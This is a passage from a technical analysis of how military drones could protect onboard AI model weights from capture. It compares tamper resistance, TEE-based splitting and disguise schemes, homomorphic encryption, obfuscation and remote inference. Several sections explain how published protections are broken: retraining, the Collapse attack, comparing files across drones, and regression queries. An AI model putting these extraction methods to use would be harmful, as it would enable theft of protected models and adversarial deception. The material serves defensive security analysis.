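Computing time may not be the main obstacle. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out that *BarraCUDA* and similar attacks recovered only a few weights, usually from untrained networks with random weights, and that no attack had recovered every layer of a realistic trained model. In their simulation, an attacker with noise-free measurements could find an AES key with fewer than ten traces but might need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even a simple network.

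Part of the difference comes from rounding. Many models use 16-bit numbers, which between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.0078. If the running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so two different guesses for a weight give exactly the same predicted emissions. The other cause is that a trained network discards detail from layer to layer. The inputs to the deeper layers vary so little that many guesses fit equally well.

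A captor who just wants to fool the model needs only an approximate copy. Making one took 5,000 perfect traces for a network with 8 layers and 20,000 for one with 11, but 200,000 were not enough for one with 21. When Qaiss and colleagues added the noise they estimated for the *BarraCUDA* measurements, they recovered 33.9 per cent of a trained model's first-layer weights and 1.74 per cent of its second-layer weights from 12.24 million traces. Even a partial copy has some value, since they found that correctly recovered early layers reduce the data needed to train a substitute and make adversarial inputs designed on the substitute work better against the original.

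These results are reassuring for models that use 16-bit numbers, but the example drone stores its weights as 4-bit numbers. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that models that calculate with integers may be easier to attack. Attack methods are also still developing. *Kraken* (2026) extends electromagnetic attacks to measurements from further away, although it assumes the attacker already knows the preceding weights.

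The comparison with AES is less reassuring for *Tessera*'s design. An enemy does not have to recover the weights one at a time if a 256-bit key on the same chip unlocks them all. A small key is easy to manage, but it also leaves the enemy much less to recover. Designers can make an AES circuit leak less, as Naskar recommends, but the security of 3 billion weights would then depend on how well they do it.

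### A key fused into the chip

Fused keys are already in use. NVIDIA's *Secure Storage* explains how the Jetson AGX Orin can derive a key for its protected storage from one burned into the chip. Like any key stored on board, it allows the drone to restart its model in flight, but it also allows a captor to do so. The captor can then submit images for as long as the board lasts, unless a limit like VECODI's prevents it.

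Research on protecting AI models on devices has paid little attention to that danger. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of models and similar intellectual property. None of the defences dealt with adversarial inputs, although about a third of the papers on attacks did.

The army can send each chip a new model key, but the fused private key that decrypts it cannot be changed for the life of the chip. If an enemy laboratory extracts the private key from one drone, it can decrypt that drone's model key and then the weights that all 200 drones share. It can also decrypt any model key it recorded the ground station sending to that drone by radio, just as an enemy can use the rekeying key in a captured radio to decrypt earlier traffic keys.

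Loading the encrypted model key before each launch, and keeping no permanent copy on the drone, restores some of the separation between keys and hardware. Once a wrecked drone loses power, its private key has nothing left to decrypt. But the drone can't restart the model in flight, and the model key is still inside the chip while the drone is running.

Unlike a cipher machine without its key, which holds no secret for an enemy to find, a drone with a fused key contains everything an enemy needs to recover the model's weights. Its owner relies on tamper resistance, the difficulty of extracting what is inside.

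*AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary, so there would be no exposed wires between memory and accelerator. The example drone would need 1.5 gigabytes of memory inside the boundary, and the module would still be on the drone.

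### Delay, cost and US anti-tamper policy

A chip's tamper resistance has to last only until the model it protects is retired. If an army replaces its model after 60 days, for example, an enemy who recovers a drone on the first day and takes 90 days to extract the weights will get a model that the drones no longer use.

The first extraction is usually the slowest, however, because the laboratory has to find a method. If the enemy again recovers a drone on the first day, extracts the next model's weights in only five days, and takes another five to design patches and issue them to his units, he can deceive the fleet for about 50 of the 60 days. The first set of weights may also remain useful even after the model is replaced. If the army made the new model by retraining the old one, a patch designed on the old weights may still work, as patches designed on a public parent did in the ARMOR experiments.

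A high extraction cost mainly deters thieves who want to save money. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes building a model's weights into a chip's circuits, and estimates that this would raise the minimum cost of extracting them from about $1,000 to more than $50,000. It argues that this would deter piracy of models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, but an army that could blind 200 enemy drones for $50,000 would probably pay. The paper concedes that side channels might lower the extraction cost. Replacing the weights would also require new chips.

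Cost estimates can also go out of date quickly. Earlier researchers estimated that equipment for monitoring a server's memory would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

American weapons policy treats delay as worth paying for. Department of Defense Directive 5200.47E defines anti-tamper as engineering intended to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical program information, roughly the technology that gives a weapon its advantage. The purpose is to slow an enemy who wants to develop countermeasures, copy the technology or alter the weapon. Delay preserves the weapon's advantage for longer and gives its owner time to work on a successor. The policy covers exported weapons as well as those in American service.

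Model weights could well count as critical information of this kind, and they should need less delay than most of it, because an army can retrain a detector in weeks or months, while the design of a missile's radar may stay in service for decades. But an army loses small drones far more often than radars and can spend much less to protect each one. The protective membrane that Boak hoped to buy for $500 in 1981 would cost about as much as the computer in a Molniya. Before paying for such protection, an army could give its own laboratory several finished drones and time how long it takes to extract the weights. The enemy might be faster, so the model's planned service life should be much shorter than the time measured.

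## Keeping a small secret part of the model in protected hardware

A model's weights have no separate secret key, but a designer can try to create one by hiding a small part of the model in protected hardware and leaving the rest readable, so that the readable part performs badly on its own. If captors could not work out the hidden part, the exposed weights would be like Kerckhoffs's cipher machine, which an army can lose to the enemy without inconvenience.

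Most designers split models for speed. The TEE in a small device has little memory and usually cannot use the GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole model inside a TEE can take up to 50 times as long. At worst, a drone that normally handles ten images a second would need five seconds for each.

### Running selected layers in a TEE

The simplest split runs a few layers in the TEE and the rest on the GPU and passes intermediate results between them. Designers have disagreed about which part to protect. In the versions that Zhang and colleagues tested, DarkneTZ protects the last layer, Serdab the first four, SOTER a random 20 per cent of the layers, and Magnitude the 1 per cent of weights with the largest values.

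All four designs are open to the same attack. A captor copies the exposed weights, takes the missing ones from a similar public model, and trains the result on images labelled by the captured model. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a public model and fewer than 1 per cent as many labelled images as the owner had used in training. The attacker's copies of partly protected models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made with black-box access alone, compared with 4.24 times for models with no protection. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, reported a range of 3.85 to 4.56, against 4.57 without protection, so the weakest design gave almost no protection against this attack.

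Moving more layers into the TEE helps, but the number needed varied so much between models and datasets that no single number suited them all. An army would have to find the right number by experiment for every new model. The number varies because the owner trains the whole model on private data before splitting it, so what the model learns from that data may end up in any layer.

The 1 per cent limit also makes defending a drone look easier than it would be. CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, has 50,000 training images, so 1 per cent is 500. A captured drone that still works and processes ten images a second would label that many in 50 seconds.

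### Altering a few hundred weights

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) made the secret much smaller. Changing 275 of the 11.17 million weights in ResNet-18, an image classifier, cut its accuracy on a ten-category test from 93 per cent to 10, the same as guessing. Changing the same number of weights at random left it at 91 per cent. The software searched for the groups of weights that mattered most and altered only those weights in them whose original values were close to one common number. The TEE therefore needs to store only that number and the 275 positions, which it uses to correct the results.

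Recording a position among 11.17 million weights takes 24 bits, so the whole secret fits into about 830 bytes. That is only about 50 times the length of a 128-bit key, but the secret is much easier to work out than a key. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, object that NNSplitter alters only about 0.002 per cent of the weights, so anyone who finds the altered ones can rebuild a nearly perfect copy. They cite earlier work on a design called GroupCover, which found that a trained model's weights form a smooth curve when sorted and that altered weights show up as clusters on it. In the ResNet-18 test, the original values were all close to −0.0012, so a captor who had found the positions could probably set those weights to zero.

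An attacker may not need to find the altered weights if he can retrain the model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues retrained an altered model, VGG-11, on 10 per cent of its original training data, and its accuracy rose from 11 per cent to 49 per cent, compared with 92 per cent before it was altered. They took this as evidence that their protection was resilient, but later researchers recovered much more of the lost accuracy.

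### Disguising whole matrices

Other designs disguise all the weights. A layer's main calculation is y = Wx, where x is the list of numbers coming in, W the table of weights and y the list going out. The TEE could add a table of random numbers R to W, let the GPU compute (W + R)x, and subtract Rx from the result. This would hide W very well, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing Rx takes as much work as computing Wx, so using the GPU would save the TEE no work. Designers therefore look for disguises that take little computation to undo.

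Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and x is (1, 2). The correct result is y = (2 × 1 + 1 × 2, 1 × 1 + 3 × 2) = (4, 7). Before exposing W, the TEE doubles the first row, triples the second and swaps them, which gives (3, 9) and (4, 2). The GPU multiplies these rows by x and gets (21, 8). The TEE then divides 21 by 3 and 8 by 2, and swaps the results back to get (4, 7). For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the TEE would do 1,000 divisions instead of a million multiplications.

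The disguise fails if the captor has the public model from which the army trained its own. Suppose the public model's rows are (2.1, 0.9) and (1, 2.8). In the exposed row (3, 9), the second number is three times the first. That ratio is much closer to the ratio in (1, 2.8) than to the one in (2.1, 0.9), so he knows where the row belongs. The exposed row is about 3.2 times as long as the matching public row, which gives him a good estimate of the true multiplier, 3. He can correct the remaining errors with a little retraining.

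ArrowCloak, a 2025 design, was meant to stop this matching by also adding a different multiple of one secret row to each row. Its designers argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as "learning with errors", a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that this argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but the designers had only rewritten their own equation to look like that problem.

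The secret row is also a weakness, because every disguised row contains some of it and standard mathematical software can find the common part and remove it. Liu and colleagues rebuilt three classifiers from the exposed weights and the public models, without querying the originals or using any training data. The copies agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs. Using many secret rows makes the attack harder. On a task with two possible answers, agreement fell from 96 per cent with 64 secret rows to 48 per cent with 512, which is no better than chance. But the TEE then has to store and compute much more, and the attack still recovered the order of 99.98 per cent of the rows.

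### One attack on five designs

Zhou, Li and colleagues showed that seven published disguises, including those of NNSplitter, SOTER and ArrowCloak, consist of the same four operations: changing a few weights, adding multiples of a few secret rows, reordering and rescaling. They then built one attack, Collapse, and tried it on five of the designs. The attacker had the public model and at most 1 per cent of the training data.

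The copies averaged 90.5 per cent accuracy across four models and a mix of image and text tasks. An attacker with the unprotected weights reached 91.1 per cent, and one who retrained the public model on the same data reached 62.5 per cent. On the image task, the attacker reached 90.3 per cent with NNSplitter protecting the model and 90.4 per cent without protection.

Every few rounds, some of these designs change how they disguise the weights, in imitation of rekeying. Collapse exploits these changes. The weights themselves stay the same, so each change gives the attacker another disguised version of them, and four versions are enough to separate the weights from the secret rows.

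Zhou, Li and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns together. It reduced Collapse's average to 62.2 per cent, about what the attacker gets from the public model alone. But they did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. The disguise is also slow. Their prototype took 903 milliseconds to run one of the 12 blocks of BERT-Base, a small language model. The GPU accounted for only 5 milliseconds, and the rest went on disguising, transferring and correcting numbers. The prototype's TEE code was in Python, so a finished product would be faster, but a drone that handles ten images a second has only 100 milliseconds to run the whole model on each image.

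### MirageNet and Amulet

Zheng and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, designed MirageNet to protect convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small grids of weights, called kernels, across them. MirageNet subtracts a secret combination of random kernels from each real kernel, adds decoy kernels and shuffles them all together. The GPU applies all the kernels to the image. The TEE then discards the decoys' results, adds back what the subtraction removed and restores the order.

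MirageNet's published algorithm subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer. Subtracting one exposed kernel from another therefore cancels the disguise, except for the shuffling, and leaves the true difference between them. Liu and colleagues exploited a shared component of this kind in ArrowCloak. They did not test MirageNet, but it seems likely to have a similar weakness.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, mix the weights more thoroughly. In a simplified form of their method, the TEE chooses two secret random matrices, A and B, and exposes AWB⁻¹ in place of W. It gives the GPU Bx in place of x. The GPU computes

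AWB⁻¹ × Bx = AWx = Ay

and the TEE multiplies the result by A⁻¹ to get y. In the example, let A have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and B the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The exposed rows are then (5, 0) and (3, 1), neither of which resembles a row of W, and the disguised input is (3, 2). The GPU computes (15, 11). A⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the TEE gets (15 − 11, −15 + 22) = (4, 7).

Amulet keeps the numbers mixed from one layer to the next because undoing a full mixing after every layer would take a lot of computation. The TEE handles only the first input and the final output. Most networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which gives wrong results when the numbers are mixed. The GPU therefore first multiplies the mixed numbers by conversion matrices, prepared by the TEE, that turn the mixing into a shuffle. It then replaces the negative numbers with zero and restores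 the mixing.

### What Amulet's proof covers

Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the mutual information between a layer's weights and what the attacker sees is zero. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so if it is zero, even unlimited computing power would not help the attacker. The proof covers each layer's weights and the numbers passing between layers, for any realistic number of queries with inputs the attacker chooses. It assumes that the TEE reveals nothing, so it does not cover side channels. It also does not cover copying the model by collecting its answers.

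Even within those limits, the published argument does not prove the claim. It shows that for any set of weights, some secret matrices would produce the numbers the attacker sees, so he cannot rule out any weights. But some weights could still be more likely than others, whereas with the crypto ignition key every possible key remained equally likely.

The proof also omits what the conversion matrices reveal about the weights when an attacker combines them with the disguised layers on either side. Of these matrices, it covers only what they reveal about the numbers passing through a layer. This gap looks serious, because the TEE builds the conversion matrices from the inverses of the matrices that hide the weights. One conversion matrix contains scaled copies of each column of such an inverse. An attacker could apparently recover those columns, though not their order or scale, and use them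 to remove all of Amulet's disguise except the reordering and rescaling that earlier attacks have already undone. Mao and colleagues do not test such an attack.

### Withholding a low-rank component

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes the strongest patterns from the weights instead of disguising them. Multiplying a column of numbers by a row gives a simple table. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (2, 1) gives a table with rows (2, 1) and (4, 2). Any table of weights is a sum of such tables, and a standard calculation lists them from largest to smallest. The sum of the first few is called a low-rank component.

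LoREnc removes the four largest components from each table of weights. In a table of 1,000 by 1,000, each component takes 2,000 numbers to store, so the method withholds 8,000 numbers, equal to 0.8 per cent of the table's size. It combines the removed components with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that suits the model to a particular task, and keeps the largest components of the result in secure hardware. Without them, the language model GPT-2 repeated the word "a" over and over. An authorised program fetches the missing part and adds it to the calculation as the model runs.

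| | MirageNet | Amulet | LoREnc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 12 models, from AlexNet to the largest GPT-2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (an image generator), GPT-2 and Llama 3 |
| Hardware | A TEE combined with a GPU | A laptop with an Intel TEE and an Nvidia GPU | A smartphone, for the speed test |
| Overhead | 71 per cent of the speed of a basic TEE and GPU system | 2.8 to 4.8 times the running time of the unprotected model | Under 1 per cent |
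| Quality of a thief's copy | 0.56 times the accuracy of a black-box copy, against 2.6 times without protection | Not measured, because the designers rely on the proof | Below the original even after retraining on 100,000 images |
| Attacker assumed | Knows the design, has public models and up to 10 per cent of the training data | Controls everything outside the TEE and can make unlimited queries | Has the stored weights and adapters and can retrain them, but cannot obtain the keys |

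MirageNet's score of 0.56 overstates the protection it can give, because a thief whose copy is worse than a black-box copy can discard the exposed weights and make a black-box copy instead, so the thief never has to settle for less than 1.0. The overhead figures are also uncertain, because the abstract of *MirageNet* still contains a note to replace one of them with the real value.

Amulet is eight to nine times as fast as running the whole model in a TEE, and it did not change any model's classification accuracy. But it needs more storage, with ResNet-50 growing from 90 megabytes to 266, mostly because of the conversion matrices.

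LoREnc has by far the lowest overhead of the three, although the phone had only enough memory to run the middle block of Stable Diffusion. Ahn and colleagues describe its protection as practical resistance, not cryptographic security. They retrained protected copies of Stable Diffusion and scored how well the pictures matched their descriptions, a test on which the original model scored 0.267.

| Images used for retraining | NNSplitter | LoREnc |
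|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.240 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.267 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 0.251 | 0.231 |

An attacker with 1,000 images could completely undo NNSplitter's protection. LoREnc was much more resistant, but an attacker with 100,000 images could still recover about three-quarters of the lost score.

A captor with a similar public model might not need so many. Retraining on a few hundred or a few thousand images usually changes a model's strongest patterns very little. If an army had made its detector by retraining a public one, the captor could calculate the four largest components of each table in the public model and add them to the captured weights. LoREnc would then have withheld the part that was easiest to replace. Ahn and colleagues did not report this test, which an army should run before relying on the method.

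### Splitting the model before training it

TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues proposed after breaking the earlier designs, separates the secret part of the model before training instead of after. The owner starts with a public model, leaves its weights unchanged, and attaches small additional pieces, called slices. Only the slices are trained on the private data. Software then removes as many slices as it can without reducing accuracy by more than a set amount. The drone's GPU would run the public model and its TEE would run the slices.

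The exposed weights then give a captor only information he could have downloaded. TEESlice also masks the numbers that pass between the TEE and the GPU, because a captor who saw enough pairs of a slice's inputs and outputs could solve for the slice's weights.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attackers did no better against TEESlice than against a model that ran entirely inside a TEE, and TEESlice needed about a tenth as much protected computation as earlier designs. Li and colleagues later extended the method to language models, using adapters as the private part. Both teams report no overall loss of accuracy, but results for individual models vary. When Mao and colleagues ran TEESlice on CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 74.7 to 71.5 per cent, while AlexNet's rose from 55.6 to 60.1 per cent.

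TEESlice answers the retraining objection better than the other designs, because a captor gains nothing from the exposed part. But it needs a good public model to build on, which an army may not have for classified infrared or radar images. Everything the army wants to hide is also in the slices, which are inside the captured drone. Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the TEE from their threat model, partly because such attacks may cost more than the attacker gains, but this is unlikely to be true for an enemy army.

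### Why hidden weights are not a key

A cipher key is random, so knowing the machine does not help an enemy guess it. A guess with a single wrong bit normally produces gibberish, so he cannot tell that he is close. Hidden weights are easier to recover because they come from the same training as the exposed weights, and often from a public model, which gives a captor a good starting guess. If some of his guesses are roughly right, the model works slightly better, and training software can follow these small improvements until the model works well. Retraining succeeded against NNSplitter for this reason, even though there are far more possible choices of 275 weights than there are 128-bit keys.

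Hidden weights are also harder to vary across a fleet. An army could use NNSplitter to alter a different 275 weights on each of 200 drones, giving each its own secret without any new training. But a captor with two drones could compare their files to see which weights the army had altered. With a third, he could take the value that at least two of the three files shared for each weight, and recover almost all the original weights without retraining. If the army altered the same weights on every drone, comparing files would reveal nothing, but a secret extracted from one drone would restore the model on all of them.

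## Computing on encrypted weights or running the model elsewhere

Every method discussed so far leaves readable weights somewhere on the drone while it flies. The drone can avoid this by computing with weights that stay encrypted throughout, or by using radio to query a model kept at a base.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Arithmetic on numbers encrypted in the ordinary way gives meaningless results, so a drone normally has to decrypt its weights before multiplying them. With homomorphic encryption, adding two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum, and multiplying them gives an encryption of their product (Kun, 2024). Neural networks consist mostly of these two operations, so a computer can in principle run one without decrypting anything.

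A toy cipher shows how this works. The key is 997, and the numbers to encrypt run from 0 to 9. The owner encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 997. A weight of 3 might become 3 + 40 + 5 × 997 = 5,028, and a weight of 2 might become 2 + 10 + 8 × 997 = 7,988. To decrypt, the owner divides by 997 and takes the last digit of the remainder. For 5,028 the remainder is 43, which ends in 3.

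Suppose the model multiplies these weights by the brightness of two pixels, 2 and 1. The correct score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. A drone that has only the encrypted weights computes 5,028 × 2 + 7,988 × 1 = 18,044. Dividing by 997 leaves a remainder of 98, which ends in 8, so the drone has calculated the right score without learning either weight.

Real ciphers use far larger numbers, but their random part also grows with every multiplication, as it does in the toy cipher. If the owner also encrypts the brightness 2, as 2 + 10 + 3 × 997 = 3,003, the product 5,028 × 3,003 leaves a remainder of 516, which correctly ends in 6. Multiplying by 3,003 again should give a remainder ending in 2, since 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. But the random part is now larger than the key, and the remainder is 210, which ends in 0. To prevent such errors, the computer has to refresh the encrypted numbers from time to time, which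 is called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 19 milliseconds for one bootstrapping on a powerful graphics processor, and a large network needs many.

### Measured times and memory

Most recent work on running neural networks under encryption uses a cipher called CKKS, which encrypts thousands of numbers together and allows calculations on all of them at once. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a language model with 8 billion weights on an encrypted text of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Two months later, You and colleagues ran the same model on a text of the same length in about a quarter of the time, using the same type of processor. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports a much slower run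 of a model that analyses DNA.

| Model | Source | Processors | Time for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | You and colleagues | Eight H100s | 4.94 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B | Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B | You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B | You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| Genomic model | *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* | One A100-class processor | 1.86 hours |

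Fan and colleagues needed 58.9 gibibytes of processor memory. The example drone has a tenth of a second to process each image. The fastest Llama run took 216 times as long and used eight processors that no small drone could carry.

The times would also be longer with encrypted weights, because all these systems encrypted only the inputs and left the weights readable. Their designers wanted to let a customer send a private question to the server of a company that already has the weights. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the model. *FHEON* (2025), a similar system, could be extended to encrypted weights, but its designers chose not to.

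A drone needs the opposite arrangement, with encrypted weights and readable images. The images don't need encrypting because a captor can photograph whatever the camera sees. This saves computation only in the first layer, because that layer's results are encrypted. From the second layer onwards, the drone has to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted weights, which *FEnc²* (2026) describes as substantially more computationally demanding than multiplying encrypted numbers by readable ones. *Fully Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning as a Service* (2021) estimated that it takes about ten times as long. That estimate is old and concerned training, but if it held for the fastest Llama run, 21.6 seconds would become more than three and a half minutes.

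Encrypted weights also take up much more space. An encrypted block in CKKS consists of two lists of large whole numbers, each with twice as many entries as the block holds values, so each value takes up four numbers. One multiplication at the 40-bit precision that You and colleagues used needs roughly 80 bits per number. At that size, an encrypted weight would occupy 40 bytes instead of half a byte, and the example drone's 1.5 gigabytes of weights would grow to about 120 gigabytes.

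### The key to the answer also opens the weights

Faster chips may eventually solve the problems of speed and space, but not the logical problem that the drone's answer is encrypted too. In the toy example the drone ends up with 18,044, which does not show whether it is looking at a truck. To act on the answer it needs the key, 997, and anyone with that key can also decrypt 5,028 and read the weight.

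In the systems for private questions, the customer has the key and the server has the model. A drone that acts alone has to fill both roles, so it must carry both the key and the model.

Converting the answer to a separate key does not protect the weights. Homomorphic ciphers let a computer convert a number from one key to another without decrypting it, so the drone could convert its answer to a second key and carry only that key. But a captor could convert the encrypted weights the same way, then decrypt them with the key on the drone.

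The drone could instead keep the key in a protected chip that decrypts only final answers. The chip would then have to tell encrypted answers from encrypted weights, but both are just numbers. A captor could give it the encrypted weight 5,028, claim that this was the model's output, and get back the actual weight, 3. The chip would need proof that the number came from running the whole approved model. *Cerium* (2025) notes that homomorphic encryption keeps data confidential but does not show that the result was computed correctly.

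If the key stays at the base, the drone can send its encrypted answer there and receive the decrypted answer, such as "truck", in reply. This protects the weights as well as any cipher machine protects its messages, since a captured drone contains no key and no readable weights. But a drone with a working radio link could send the image and let the base run the model, which would be far quicker.

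### Program obfuscation

Cryptographers have looked for a way, called obfuscation, to put a secret inside a program so that anyone can run the program without being able to extract the secret. In the strongest form of obfuscation, a user who has the program would learn only what its inputs and outputs reveal. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program.

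*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation as the workable weaker form that this result does not rule out. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) defines it formally for any two programs, C₀ and C₁, that have the same size and give the same output for every input. An obfuscator O is secure if no efficient test can tell O(C₀) from O(C₁). For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. After obfuscation, nobody could tell which formula the programmer had used.

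Later work showed that, for efficient obfuscators, this promise is equivalent to hiding as much as any obfuscation could, although it may seem weak because it does not mention secrets. But no obfuscation can hide everything. In the four-pixel model used earlier, a captor can set one pixel to 1 and the others to 0 and read a weight from the score, however well the owner has disguised the program.

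In theory, obfuscation would let a drone carry its decryption key without a captor being able to extract it. *MachinaIO*, a research proposal by Sora and Enrico for the Ethereum blockchain, describes the design. The main calculation runs under homomorphic encryption, and a separate system produces a proof that the computer followed the approved steps. A small obfuscated program contains the decryption key, checks the proof, and decrypts the answer only if the proof is valid. A captor who submitted an encrypted weight would have no valid proof, so the program would not decrypt it. The drone could then act alone, without relying on tamper-resistant hardware.

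Nobody can build this yet. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The proof alone would be more than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. The roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO* sets a goal of 64 bits for 2026 and lists the project as 10 per cent complete.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park write in *Diamond iO* (2025, last revised June 2026) that obfuscation "remains far from practical". They estimate that they made one step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time, so even if it took only a nanosecond, the whole calculation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, over two million times the age of the universe. Working demonstrations are quicker partly because they use smaller numbers than the security proofs require. Suegami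 and Bottazzi are more optimistic in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (2025) and describe the missing pieces as technically concrete. One of them is a practical way to prove that a homomorphic calculation is correct, which the drone would also need. Even if obfuscation became practical, the drone would have to run its model under homomorphic encryption and accept the resulting delay.

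### Sending images to a remote model

Running the model on a server at a base keeps the weights off the drone and requires only ordinary technology. The drone sends an image, and the server sends back the answer. This is already common in research. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) found that most drones that follow spoken or written instructions rely on a computer on the ground.

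Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, compared three ways of running SmolVLM-256M, a small model that answers written questions about images. They ran it entirely on an Nvidia Jetson, entirely on a server with a much larger graphics processor, and split between the two. They calculated the radio delay from recorded 4G network speeds.

| | On the drone | On the server | Divided |
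|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent for each question | 10 kilobytes | 821 kilobytes | 376 kilobytes |
| Total delay at 2.1 megabits a second | 2.77 seconds | 3.87 seconds | 3.59 seconds |
| Total delay at 43.5 megabits a second | 2.73 seconds | 0.83 seconds | 2.19 seconds |
| Total delay at 65 megabits a second | 2.73 seconds | 0.77 seconds | 2.17 seconds |
| Drone's energy for running the model | 26 joules | None | 15 joules |

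The server answered more than three times as fast as the drone could over a good connection, but it was slower over a poor one, which sometimes dropped to zero so that no answer could arrive. To send ten images of this size a second, the example drone would need about 66 megabits a second, the full capacity of the best connection in the test, and a fleet of 200 would need 200 times as much.

A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 15 metres while it waits 0.77 seconds for an answer, and 77 metres in 3.87 seconds. That may not matter for reconnaissance, but it rules out steering around a tree. Small onboard models built for the purpose can be much quicker. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) reports a steering command every 51 milliseconds from a model on a Jetson AGX Orin, in which time the drone would travel one metre. Steady timing matters too. In a *C2Flight* (2026) simulation, a remote computer sent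 more updates a second than an onboard one, but the onboard system could fly faster without failing because the radio link added delays of varying length.

Jamming is a more serious weakness than delay. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, warns that systems which look modern on paper fail once the enemy cuts the link. A drone that only needs a key by radio after a restart can keep working through most jamming, but a drone with a remote model loses access to it within a second. If jamming lasted the whole flight on 60 per cent of flights, the invented figure used earlier, the drone would be without its model on at least 60 per cent of flights. Some attack drones in Ukraine trail an optical fibre that jammers cannot affect, and could use a remote model as far as the fibre reaches. Others would need a simpler onboard model as a backup, which the enemy could capture.

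The army must also decide where to put the server. If it is in a vehicle with the ground crew, a few kilometres from the front, the enemy might capture the vehicle and the weights. A distant data centre is safer, but the images must travel over more links, any of which can fail.

### Dividing the model between drone and base

In the divided arrangement, the Jetson ran the part of SmolVLM that turns an image into a compact list of numbers, and the server ran the part that turns those numbers into words. The size of the list depends on the image's shape, not its resolution. Azimi and colleagues found that the drone would send at most 0.6 megabytes even for their largest images, which were more than 20 megabytes as ordinary picture files. For very small images, sending the picture itself required less data.

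Dividing the model did not give the shortest delay under any of the three connections. It would still help an army protect the model, because the drone carries only part of the weights. The rest stay at the base instead of in a protected chip on the drone, which an enemy laboratory could open. If the army leaves a public image encoder unchanged on the drone and trains only the part at the base on its own data, the drone carries no secret weights.

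The division has to be simple, because passing numbers back and forth many times can expose the model's weights. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, the client computer helps with the calculation at several points and so sees the input and output of each segment of the model. An attacker can then work out each segment's weights separately by ordinary regression, the standard way of fitting a formula to data. If a layer's table of weights has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the input (1, 0) gives the first column, (2, 1), and the input (0, 1) gives the second, (1, 3). Two queries reveal all four weights, and a layer with 1,000 inputs would take 1,000 queries. In the arrangement that Azimi and colleagues tested, the drone sends numbers once and gets back only a written answer, which makes the weights much harder to work out.

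### Capable remote models and small onboard ones

The most capable models, which an army would least like to lose, are also the hardest to carry. According to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the most sophisticated models will probably need computing power outside the drone, and therefore links that an enemy can jam or exploit. Smaller models can run on the drone but are less capable. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two, with the best autonomy appearing first on remote computers and on a few large, expensive platforms.

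Armies may not keep running large models at the base. GovAI estimates that, if current trends continue, models as capable as today's best will fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest. It adds that they may still not work well there, since large general-purpose models are too slow for many fast tasks. But once such models fit, jamming will give armies a strong reason to move them from the base to the drone, where the enemy can capture them.

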